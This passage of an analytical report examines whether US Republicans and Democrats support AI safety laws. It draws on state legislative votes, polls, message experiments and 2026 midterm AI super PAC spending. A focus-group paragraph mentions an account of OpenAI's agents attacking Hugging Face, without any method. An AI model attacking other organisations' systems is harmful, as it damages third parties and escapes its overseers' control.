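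Republican support was about 11% in one chamber and 42% in the other, for nearly the same bill in the same week. If fairness provisions automatically drove Republicans away, the two levels of support should have been closer.

House Republicans in Colorado also opposed a milder AI bill, HB 1468, which the legislature passed that spring. It mostly reorganised a state task force on AI and biometric technology. Two of its 14 sponsors were Republicans, but all 18 House Republicans present for the final vote opposed it, according to LegiScan. They opposed this bill more strongly than the discrimination law, which suggests that bias was not their only objection.

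The discrimination law never took effect in its original form. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor promised to revise it almost as soon as Polis had signed it, because of concerns from the technology industry. Several attempts to revise it failed in 2025. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with SB 189, by 57 votes to six in the House and 34 to one in the Senate.

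Under the new law, which takes effect in January 2027, an organisation must tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. People who are turned down can ask for a human review and correct false data about themselves. Developers no longer have to tell the attorney general how they built their systems and what risks of discrimination they found, according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The ACLU of Colorado and the state Chamber of Commerce supported this version. So did Mark Baisley, a Republican senator who strongly opposes regulation and had voted against the 2024 law. He was pleased that industry leaders "can live with this".

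In SB 189, as in Idaho's compromise, legislators gave up demands for evidence about bias and required openness instead. But the law still addresses fairness, since the attorney general can pursue companies whose systems discriminate. Republicans were willing to vote for a law against AI discrimination once its duties were lighter and business had accepted it. The state AFL-CIO, which represents unions, told legislators that the bill might be the best they could get but should not be a model for other states.

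### Safety bills in New York, Illinois and California

In June 2025, New York's legislature considered one bill on AI safety and one on fairness. The RAISE Act required the largest AI developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and disclose safety incidents. It passed the Senate almost unanimously on 12 June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. On the same day the Senate passed S1169, a bill against algorithmic discrimination that required independent audits and created a right to human review. The Assembly sent S1169 to its Rules Committee and never held a floor vote, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*.

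Keeping the bills apart meant that RAISE, the safety bill, didn't have to wait when S1169, the fairness bill, stalled. An advocate of separation could call this a success, whatever stopped S1169. But Republicans weren't the obstacle, because Democrats had a large majority in the Assembly and could have passed S1169 without them.

The most striking vote was in Illinois, on SB 315, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of those developers. According to The X Radio, it passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five in May 2026. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republican senators voted for it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it that July.

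No member of the Illinois House voted against the law, which is called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. By the time of the vote, Republican leaders in Washington had been attacking "woke AI" for more than two years, and the vice president had said he hadn't come to Paris to talk about AI safety. If the phrase itself had become unacceptable to Republicans, at least one House member should have voted no.

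| Bill | Main subject | House or Assembly | Senate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Discrimination | Democrats 39–6, Republicans 2–16 | Democrats 18–4, Republicans 5–7 (first vote) | LegiScan; Colorado Capitol Watch |
| Colorado SB 189 (2026) | Notice and appeal for AI decisions | 57–6 | 34–1 | The Colorado Sun |
| New York S1169 (2025) | Discrimination | No floor vote | Passed | *As New York legislature adjourns* |
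| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Passed | Almost unanimous | IAPP |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | 110–0 | 52–5 | The X Radio |

California's two safety bills are less useful as evidence about Republicans, because Democrats' majorities there are so large that Republican votes rarely decide outcomes. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and allowed the attorney general to sue them. The state Senate first passed it in May 2024 by 32 votes to one, and the Assembly passed it that August by about three to one. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it.

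A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Neither bill dealt with discrimination, and both included a public computing cluster, which progressives had wanted. SB 53 succeeded mainly because it required less of companies.

Only two House Republicans in Colorado voted for the 2024 discrimination law, while no House Republican in Illinois voted against the safety law. This may suggest that bills get more Republican support when they leave fairness out, but the votes were two years apart, in different states, on bills that placed different duties on different companies. A better test would be for one legislature to vote on a frontier-model bill both with and without a bias audit, which none of these states did. Idaho did something similar, but for software used in bail decisions.

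Illinois allows a slightly closer comparison, because Democrats controlled the legislature for both of its votes. Some Republicans there opposed the reporting of race in 2021, and in 2026 nearly all of them supported a safety law with audits. This fits the view that fairness provisions lose votes, and it suggests that they do so only for the bills that contain them.

### Lobbying and the cost of regulation

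Industry lobbying explains many of these votes at least as well as fairness does. In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups to listen to about AI. Republican votes in the four early cases also tended to follow business opinion. In Colorado, insurers were united against the insurance bill, and Republicans opposed it. The facial recognition bill had few opponents, who had little support from users of the technology, and Republicans split. In Illinois, the Chamber of Commerce supported the 2019 bill on video interviews, which passed easily.

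In Idaho, insurers who back bail bonds lobbied for regulation. They lose customers when courts release people without bail, so software that helps courts do this threatens their business. The head of their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped to draft HB 118 and testified for it. This lobbying may have helped the bill win a unanimous vote, but it doesn't explain why the bill became so much more popular after the amendment. The insurers had wanted the bill from the start, and it only just got out of committee while it still required proof about bias.

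The companies' positions on frontier bills differed just as much. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout its passage, according to The X Radio. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments to the bill drew on requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. The amendments delayed the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability, but they also added some transparency duties and fees. One commentator told WTTW News that the bill went as far as lawmakers thought was "politically achievable".

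A Republican who voted for SB 315 could therefore support AI safety without angering the companies the bill would regulate. The vote shows that the subject alone didn't put Republicans off, but it leaves open how they would vote if OpenAI and Anthropic asked them to vote no.

Dislike of regulation also matters, but it depends on who has to comply. Colorado's 2024 law applied to any employer, lender or landlord that used AI for important decisions, and nearly every legislator's district has some of them. SB 315 applies to a handful of very large developers, most of them based in California, so an Illinois Republican could vote to have them audited without hearing complaints from local businesses. Frontier safety bills have this advantage whether or not anyone has separated them from AI ethics, and advocates of separation could easily mistake it for a benefit of leaving fairness out.

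### Competition with China and Democratic opposition

Evidence that concern about competition with China affected the state votes is harder to find. People with this concern usually fear that rules will slow American developers, so they should oppose frontier bills most. Yet two frontier bills, RAISE and SB 315, were among the most popular in the comparison. Disclosure and audit requirements may be too light to look like a threat to the American lead. A law that delayed a model's release by months would better test whether this concern leads to opposition.

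Colorado legislators worried about losing companies to other states. Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, complained that too much of the discussion of SB 189 had been about keeping the state competitive. In a 2021 survey of legislators by Jacobson and colleagues, the main difference in answers was between favouring innovation and favouring ethics and careful management, and it had little to do with party. The survey came before chip export controls and the recent talk of a race, so it can't rule out a stronger effect now, particularly in Congress.

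The opposition that mattered most to SB 1047 came from Democrats, so Republican dislike of equity doesn't explain why the bill failed. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress spoke out against it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

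Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who would later support more money for the federal testing centre, objected to the bill partly because it neglected fairness. In August 2024 she wrote to its sponsor that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, including discrimination and misinformation. She had other objections too, so a bias audit might not have won her over, and Newsom signed SB 53 without one. But in a state where Democrats decide what becomes law, a safety bill can lose more support by omitting fairness than by including it.

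## Do wording and messengers change opinion across party lines?

Legislators have usually heard what companies, unions and party leaders want by the time they vote on an AI bill, but most voters have not. In polls, Republicans and Democrats give similar answers about testing AI systems before release, but differ more over whether they trust the government to regulate AI.

Polls alone can't show whether being linked with AI ethics has reduced public support for AI safety. Experimenters have tested several kinds of messages about AI, but no published experiment seems to have varied this link.

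### Concern, testing rules and trust

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned in June 2025. In 2023 the figures were 59% and 46%, and in 2021 only 31% of Democrats were more concerned. The 2025 survey covered 5,023 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses.

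Democrats may since have become the more worried party. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had a higher opinion of AI than a year earlier. This fits the figures Saunders cites, in which Democrats view AI much less favourably than Republicans do.

The most detailed recent poll on which AI laws voters support is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. In one question, respondents chose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, and no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal. The standards were chosen by 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. The institute calls the partisan differences on its main questions negligible.

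That is a little too confident. The sample had only about 340 Republicans, so a gap between the parties of less than roughly ten points could easily be due to chance. The institute also wrote the questions, and "no regulation" is a weak alternative, since few politicians who dislike a safety bill would describe their own position that way. A choice between required and voluntary government review was a harder test, and voters still preferred required review by 65% to 22%.

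Polls by other sponsors had similar results. In a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 71% of Republican voters wanted mandatory independent security testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). A Vanderbilt University poll found slightly more support for regulating AI among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). In a University of Maryland survey, 79% of respondents overall supported requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024.

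Republicans and Democrats disagree more when a question mentions a downside of regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted it than didn't.

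Trust in the government to regulate AI follows party more closely, and Democrats have recently become the more distrustful party. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024 that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, probably because Trump had replaced Biden. A Democrat who wants models tested may therefore distrust the officials who would test them, and a poll about testing alone would not measure that distrust.

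Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms, so neither owned the issue by the usual definition. Navigator Research found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans, while a majority trusted neither or didn't know. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026 also found little faith in either party (The Washington Times, 2026).

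### Where the gaps of 11 to 14 points come from

By contrast, *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, a compilation of 2026 polls by the consultancy Penta Group, describes a partisan gap that "holds remarkably steady" at 11 to 14 points across water, electricity, data centre siting, national security and infrastructure investment.

The five numbers behind this claim don't match those five areas. Two are 11-point gaps, one from Heatmap News on data centres and one from Pew on who is to blame for rising electricity costs. The Heatmap figure appears to come from a question about a national moratorium on data centres, which 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported. The other three concern safety reviews, trust in government and worry about losing a job. None of the five measures opinion on national security.

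The 13-point gap in trust matches Pew's February figures. The 12-point gap on safety reviews, which Penta credits to the AI Policy Institute via NBC News, matches a poll in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" before companies could widely release the most advanced models. But in the institute's June survey, Republicans were two points more supportive than Democrats of a formal review before release. Wording or chance could explain the difference, but either way the gap doesn't look steady.

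Penta takes its widest gap, 14 points on fear of losing a job, from Reuters/Ipsos. Other polls found larger and smaller gaps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, found an 18-point gap among people with jobs. In the poll that Axios reported in May, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages, an eight-point gap.

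| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Favour regulating AI (March 2026) | 56% | 61% | Axios |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation (June 2026) | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal review before release (June 2026) | 64% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal review before wide release (separate question) | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
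| Government test before use, including for bias | 81% | 84% | University of Maryland |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (February 2026) | 74% | 61% | Pew Research Center |
| Workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI (early 2026) | 50% | 32% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The gaps are mostly small on rules and larger on trust and jobs.

### Security wording and fairness wording

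Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June survey were more likely to support "safety testing" than "national security testing", the opposite of what advocates of security reframing would expect. In each party, 72% of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing for national security. Across the whole sample, the national security wording was the least popular of eight ways of asking about federal oversight.

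Republicans were the more supportive party under the security wording only because Democratic support fell further. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that wording, because the questions also differed in other ways. The second proposed government testing, for example, which some Republicans may have disliked. More Republicans than Democrats supported export controls to keep AI technology from adversaries (72% against 61%), but that doesn't show that security language increases support for testing American models, which is a different policy.

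A message test offers somewhat more support for security wording. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

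This method ranks messages against each other. It has no control group, so it can't show whether a message about weapons changes anyone's mind about a testing bill. A Trump voter might find that message more compelling than the other three on the screen and still oppose the bill.

Fairness is harder to assess because no one seems to have run an experiment showing some respondents an AI safety bill with a fairness provision and others the same bill without it. Trippenbach and colleagues came closest with their messages on inequality, which ranked low overall and did best among people aged 25 to 34.

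The University of Maryland survey suggests, however, that the mere mention of bias does not drive many ordinary Republicans away. In the survey, 84% of Republicans supported requiring a government test that the question said would check whether an AI program might break regulations, make biased decisions or have security weaknesses.

"Biased" means different things to different people, though. A Republican who remembers Gemini's images may have taken the word to mean bias against conservatives. Idaho's legislators were arguing about racial bias in bail decisions, and both sides knew it. A survey could separate these meanings by asking some people about "racial bias" and others about "political bias".

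### Extinction messages

AI ethics researchers have often complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans, recruited online between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

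Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in later studies, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The extinction headlines had a small but fairly consistent effect, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

Reading about extinction didn't reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too, by 0.18 points. The only real hint of distraction came in the second study, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it.

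This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a person can worry about both harms after reading five headlines, but a congressional committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology but report no results by party in the main article, so the effect among Republicans could differ from the average.

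Evidence conflicts on whether extinction messages win people over. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the weakest of their six themes and the worst or second-worst for most groups of respondents. They suggest psychological reasons, including people's reluctance to think about death, but their test measured the messages' appeal and can't confirm any of these reasons.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, got a more hopeful result from an event of about an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented his case at Harvard. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience joined in. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.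 Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterward and none gave a lower one.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and many already thought the danger was high. There was no comparison group, and no one recorded the attendees' party affiliation. The speaker also helped report the results. The event still suggests that a ranking of one-line messages may underestimate the effect of a longer conversation, but few voters will spend an hour on superintelligence.

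### Would appeals to conservative values work?

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. Geoffrey Miller tried this when he told national conservatives that AI threatened faith and family. In a 2013 experiment, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after reading about contamination and purity, but not after reading about harm and care, the usual environmentalist themes.

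Nobody appears to have published the same kind of test for AI catastrophe, with results by party. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give a reason to doubt that the effect would carry over. They used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, questions that an appeal to faith or family wouldn't settle.

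However, podcast guests have thought about AI far more than most voters have. Someone with no opinion on how an AI system could escape control may still decide based on values. The debate about AI companions was also more about values and definitions, and it is much closer to the main subject of Miller's speech.

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, nationally and in six states, on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly opposed preemption. Respondents read some moral statements about AI without being told who had made them. 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man". On the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, 32% agreed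 and 31% disagreed.

Agreeing with the Pope's sentence commits people to very little, so its popularity isn't surprising. Toscano and Stone removed every name, so their results can't show whether Republicans would agree more with Hawley's words if they knew he wrote them.

### Who delivers the message

AE Studio believed that approaching Republicans as fellow conservatives helped persuade them. No published experiment appears to have given people the same argument for AI safety and randomly attributed it to a conservative or a liberal.

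The closest evidence comes from focus groups. In July and August 2026, a research firm played pro-safety scripts to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions on dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

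For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had sounded like conjecture now seemed real.

That is useful advice for anyone writing a speech, but it is weak evidence about messengers, because the firm also changed the script in other ways, such as admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, and tested the new version weeks later. The firm doesn't say how many people took part. A fair test of the messenger would have kept the Hugging Face story and changed only who told it.

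The groups also reacted differently to particular rules than to "regulation" in general. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the idea of more regulation, but grudgingly accepted measures such as requiring companies to have a "kill switch" or to report worrying incidents. In the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, advocates could win support for some safety rules without first convincing people that AI might escape human control.

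Telling people that a messenger is biased against their party can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party, and this warning reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

Trump attaches the same kind of label when he calls Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Republicans who believe him may discount what the company says about bioweapons. But people judge a company's political statements differently from a chatbot's economic facts, so the 28% figure isn't a forecast for AI policy. Even with the label, the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect.

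### When party leaders take sides

Toscano and Stone ran the closest thing to a party-cue experiment on AI. They randomly assigned each respondent to hear about a Republican or a Democratic candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

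Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Republican-aligned voters' reactions to preemption depended on where they lived. In the 17 states where Trump did best, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while in Democratic states they favoured such candidates. Party alone evidently didn't determine their views. However, Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and none of the three positions concerned testing for catastrophic risk.

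This experiment measured support for candidates, not for the policies they backed. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, asked 747 Democrats about a bill to block state AI laws and told them that it came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress. About 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. All 747 saw Trump's name, so we can't tell how much it added to the opposition.

Party cues have a well-established effect on opinion about other subjects. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a trade agreement and randomly varied the parties' positions on it. People became significantly less supportive when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Democratic enthusiasm alone might therefore lower Republican support for an AI testing bill, as Merkley and Stecula think it did for climate science.

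Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about who gains and loses from AI already correlate with political preferences. They conclude that politicians could easily turn these differences into a partisan dispute.

A message that succeeds in a survey may do little to prevent this. Suppose a well-written argument raises Republican support for a testing bill from 66% to 70%. Everyone in the survey read the argument, saw no rebuttal, and gave their opinion minutes later. In a real campaign, perhaps a quarter of Republican voters would see the argument, so support would rise by about one point, to 67%. If Trump then attacked the bill and support fell by 15 points, it would end at 52%. These numbers are invented, but a president reaches far more Republican voters than a safety group can.

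Strong arguments may also lose their influence when parties are polarised. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2013 by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, in which participants read strong or weak arguments on each side of an issue, along with no party cues, cues from parties that weren't polarised, or cues from polarised parties. Without polarisation, people tended to favour the side with the stronger arguments. When the parties were polarised, they followed their own party even when its arguments were weaker, and felt more confident in their opinions.

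So the four-point gain in the example might disappear once the parties disagree sharply. That would support the view that safety advocates should try to get bills passed while few voters are paying attention. It also suggests that a Republican senator's endorsement may help more than a better slogan, if it keeps party cues from polarising.

Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that people followed their party significantly less when they learned that it had taken its position because of lobbyists and campaign donors. In AI politics, opponents could say that donors influenced politicians who benefit from the money behind Leading the Future, and could make the same charge against those who accept help from Anthropic's allies.

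### An experiment on separation from AI ethics

A decisive experiment could start with the imaginary bill on testing frontier models. Everyone would read the same description of the tests. The researchers would then randomly vary what else people read:

- The bill might contain nothing more, a racial-bias audit, or an equally burdensome audit of something unrelated to fairness, such as energy use.
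- The safety group behind the bill might say nothing about AI ethics, support a separate bill on bias, or publicly reject any connection with "woke AI".
- The article might mention no politicians, supporters from both parties, Democrats alone, or Democrats in favour and Trump against.

The energy audit is included because the Illinois votes combined a new reporting duty with a mention of race, making it hard to tell which one Republicans objected to. Equal dislike of both audits among Republicans would mean they were objecting to regulation, whereas dislike of only the bias audit would be better explained by its focus on fairness.

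The question people answered afterwards would matter just as much. A Republican who opposes the bill with the bias audit may simply oppose the audit. To detect partisan coding, researchers would also have to ask about the weapons tests alone. If support for those tests fell when the audit appeared beside them, the audit's reputation would have spread to the tests, as advocates of separation fear. If only support for the whole bill fell, a companion bill would solve the problem without anyone having to disavow anything.

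Such a study would be expensive. If about 65% of Republicans already support the tests, researchers would need roughly 1,000 Republicans per version to have a good chance of detecting a six-point change, and about 4,000 per version for a three-point change. They would need even more to test whether disavowal still helps after Trump has opposed the bill. They would also need enough Democrats to see whether disavowal loses as many Democrats as it gains Republicans, and a second survey some weeks later to see which effects last.

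Two recent projects address parts of this question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether people prefer AI rules that protect safety or promote innovation, and whether they prefer governments or companies to write them. Its hypothesis is that people on the left will prefer government-written rules more strongly than people on the right. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered trial with fieldwork planned until November 2026, asks participants to think about different parts of their identity, then measures their support for policies on national security and discrimination. To answer the question about separation, both studies would need to include the bias audit, the disavowal and the opposing politicians.

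Even the full experiment would miss some of the effect, because years of politics would already have shaped participants' views. A Republican who regards all "AI safety" as censorship will not change his mind just because the bill he is shown leaves out bias. Researchers could first ask participants what they think the phrase means, then compare those who mention weapons with those who mention speech.

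## Did support from both parties hold? Votes and elections of 2025 and 2026

No experiment has measured how an association with AI ethics affects support for AI safety, but senators and voters have made several decisions about AI since 2025. The most lopsided was on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill.

### Who opposed the moratorium

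The House had passed the bill that May by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that only states wanting certain federal broadband money would have to hold off on regulating AI. This helped the clause qualify for budget reconciliation, which needs no Democratic votes.

Much of the opposition was about states' powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the House bill but said afterwards that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium, which she called a violation of states' rights. She also said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, which is closer to the worries of safety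 researchers than most Republican objections were.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee did the most to defeat the clause. Her state is a centre of the music industry, and in 2024 it passed a law against using AI to imitate performers' voices without permission. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. About a day later she withdrew her support, saying the clause could let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

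Blackburn's list does not mention catastrophe, and its last item is the complaint behind "woke AI", which she used here as a reason to keep state regulation. Safety advocates also opposed the moratorium. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, and Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything similar. Safety advocates helped the coalition, but the Republicans who broke with their leaders mostly gave other reasons.

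The margin also exaggerates how many senators felt strongly. Removing the clause took a simple majority, so the 47 Democrats needed only four Republicans. Once those four were certain, the other Republicans had little reason to vote publicly for a clause that was going to be removed. Even Cruz voted to remove his own clause, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote is good evidence that senators disliked overriding the states without offering anything in return, but much weaker evidence of how many of the 99 would vote to test frontier models.

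### Preemption after the vote

House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up in December after members of both parties objected. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules that conflicted with his policy.

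The order called for the draft to spare state laws on child safety but made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk, evidently because the White House had learned which objections could defeat it.

The order's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force AI models to give false answers. This is some of the best evidence for separation, because the president used a fairness law to justify a campaign against state AI laws in general, which also threatened California's law on catastrophic risk.

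But the White House also opposed a safety bill from a Republican. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the administration pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. He kept talking about AI safety, criticised the super PACs' money, and won his race for the state Senate in June. If the White House opposed state regulation of AI developers whatever the subject, fairness can't explain its objection.

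Congress still hadn't passed preemption by the November 2026 elections, despite Obernolte and Trahan's draft and the White House's talks with Blackburn.

### How much the AI groups spent

The fight over the moratorium also drew money into elections. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Politico, treats the fight as the turning point because the industry's attempt to block state laws brought together an unusual coalition against it. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed some months later.

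Anthropic donated to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The super PACs needed other donors. One was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

Leading the Future announced a larger fundraising total than its federal filings showed. In April, the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cited a tally of federal filings showing that the group had raised just over $75 million and spent $23.5 million. The higher figure appears to include pledges, and at least one large pledge was withdrawn. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a second $25 million donation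 after many of his employees objected.

Totals for the whole election vary with what each compiler counts and where the numbers come from. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives Bloomberg's figures, which are the highest, but Public First supplied its own figure. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker of federal filings run by Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety work. Gage's institute works in progressive campaign technology. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes a total from a tracker run by Molly White, a critic of the technology industry.

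| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $27.9 million | Industry super PACs, reported spending on candidates to 6 November | Gage |
| $44.4 million | Safety and populist super PACs, same basis | Gage |
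| $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate races | Stan |

The lower figures leave out spending such as overheads and money passed to other groups, but that may not explain the whole difference. For example, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, says that Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries alone, nearly as much as Gage's figure for the industry side in the whole cycle. In all the totals, the groups favouring regulation spent more than those opposing it.

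That was a surprise, because Leicht had expected Leading the Future's money to frighten legislators away from frontier safety. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that the group still had $31.5 million at midyear, and Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million. In Sledge's analysis of filings to late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

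### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million trying to defeat him. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million in spending by pro-safety groups to support him, about $15 million of it from Public First.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters in this very Democratic district rejected it. Bores's side outspent the other by more than two to one, so it is hard to argue that Leading the Future's spending decided the race. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either AI company when protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

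The race affected donors more than it affected the argument about AI. It contributed to the revolt at OpenAI that cost Leading the Future its $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

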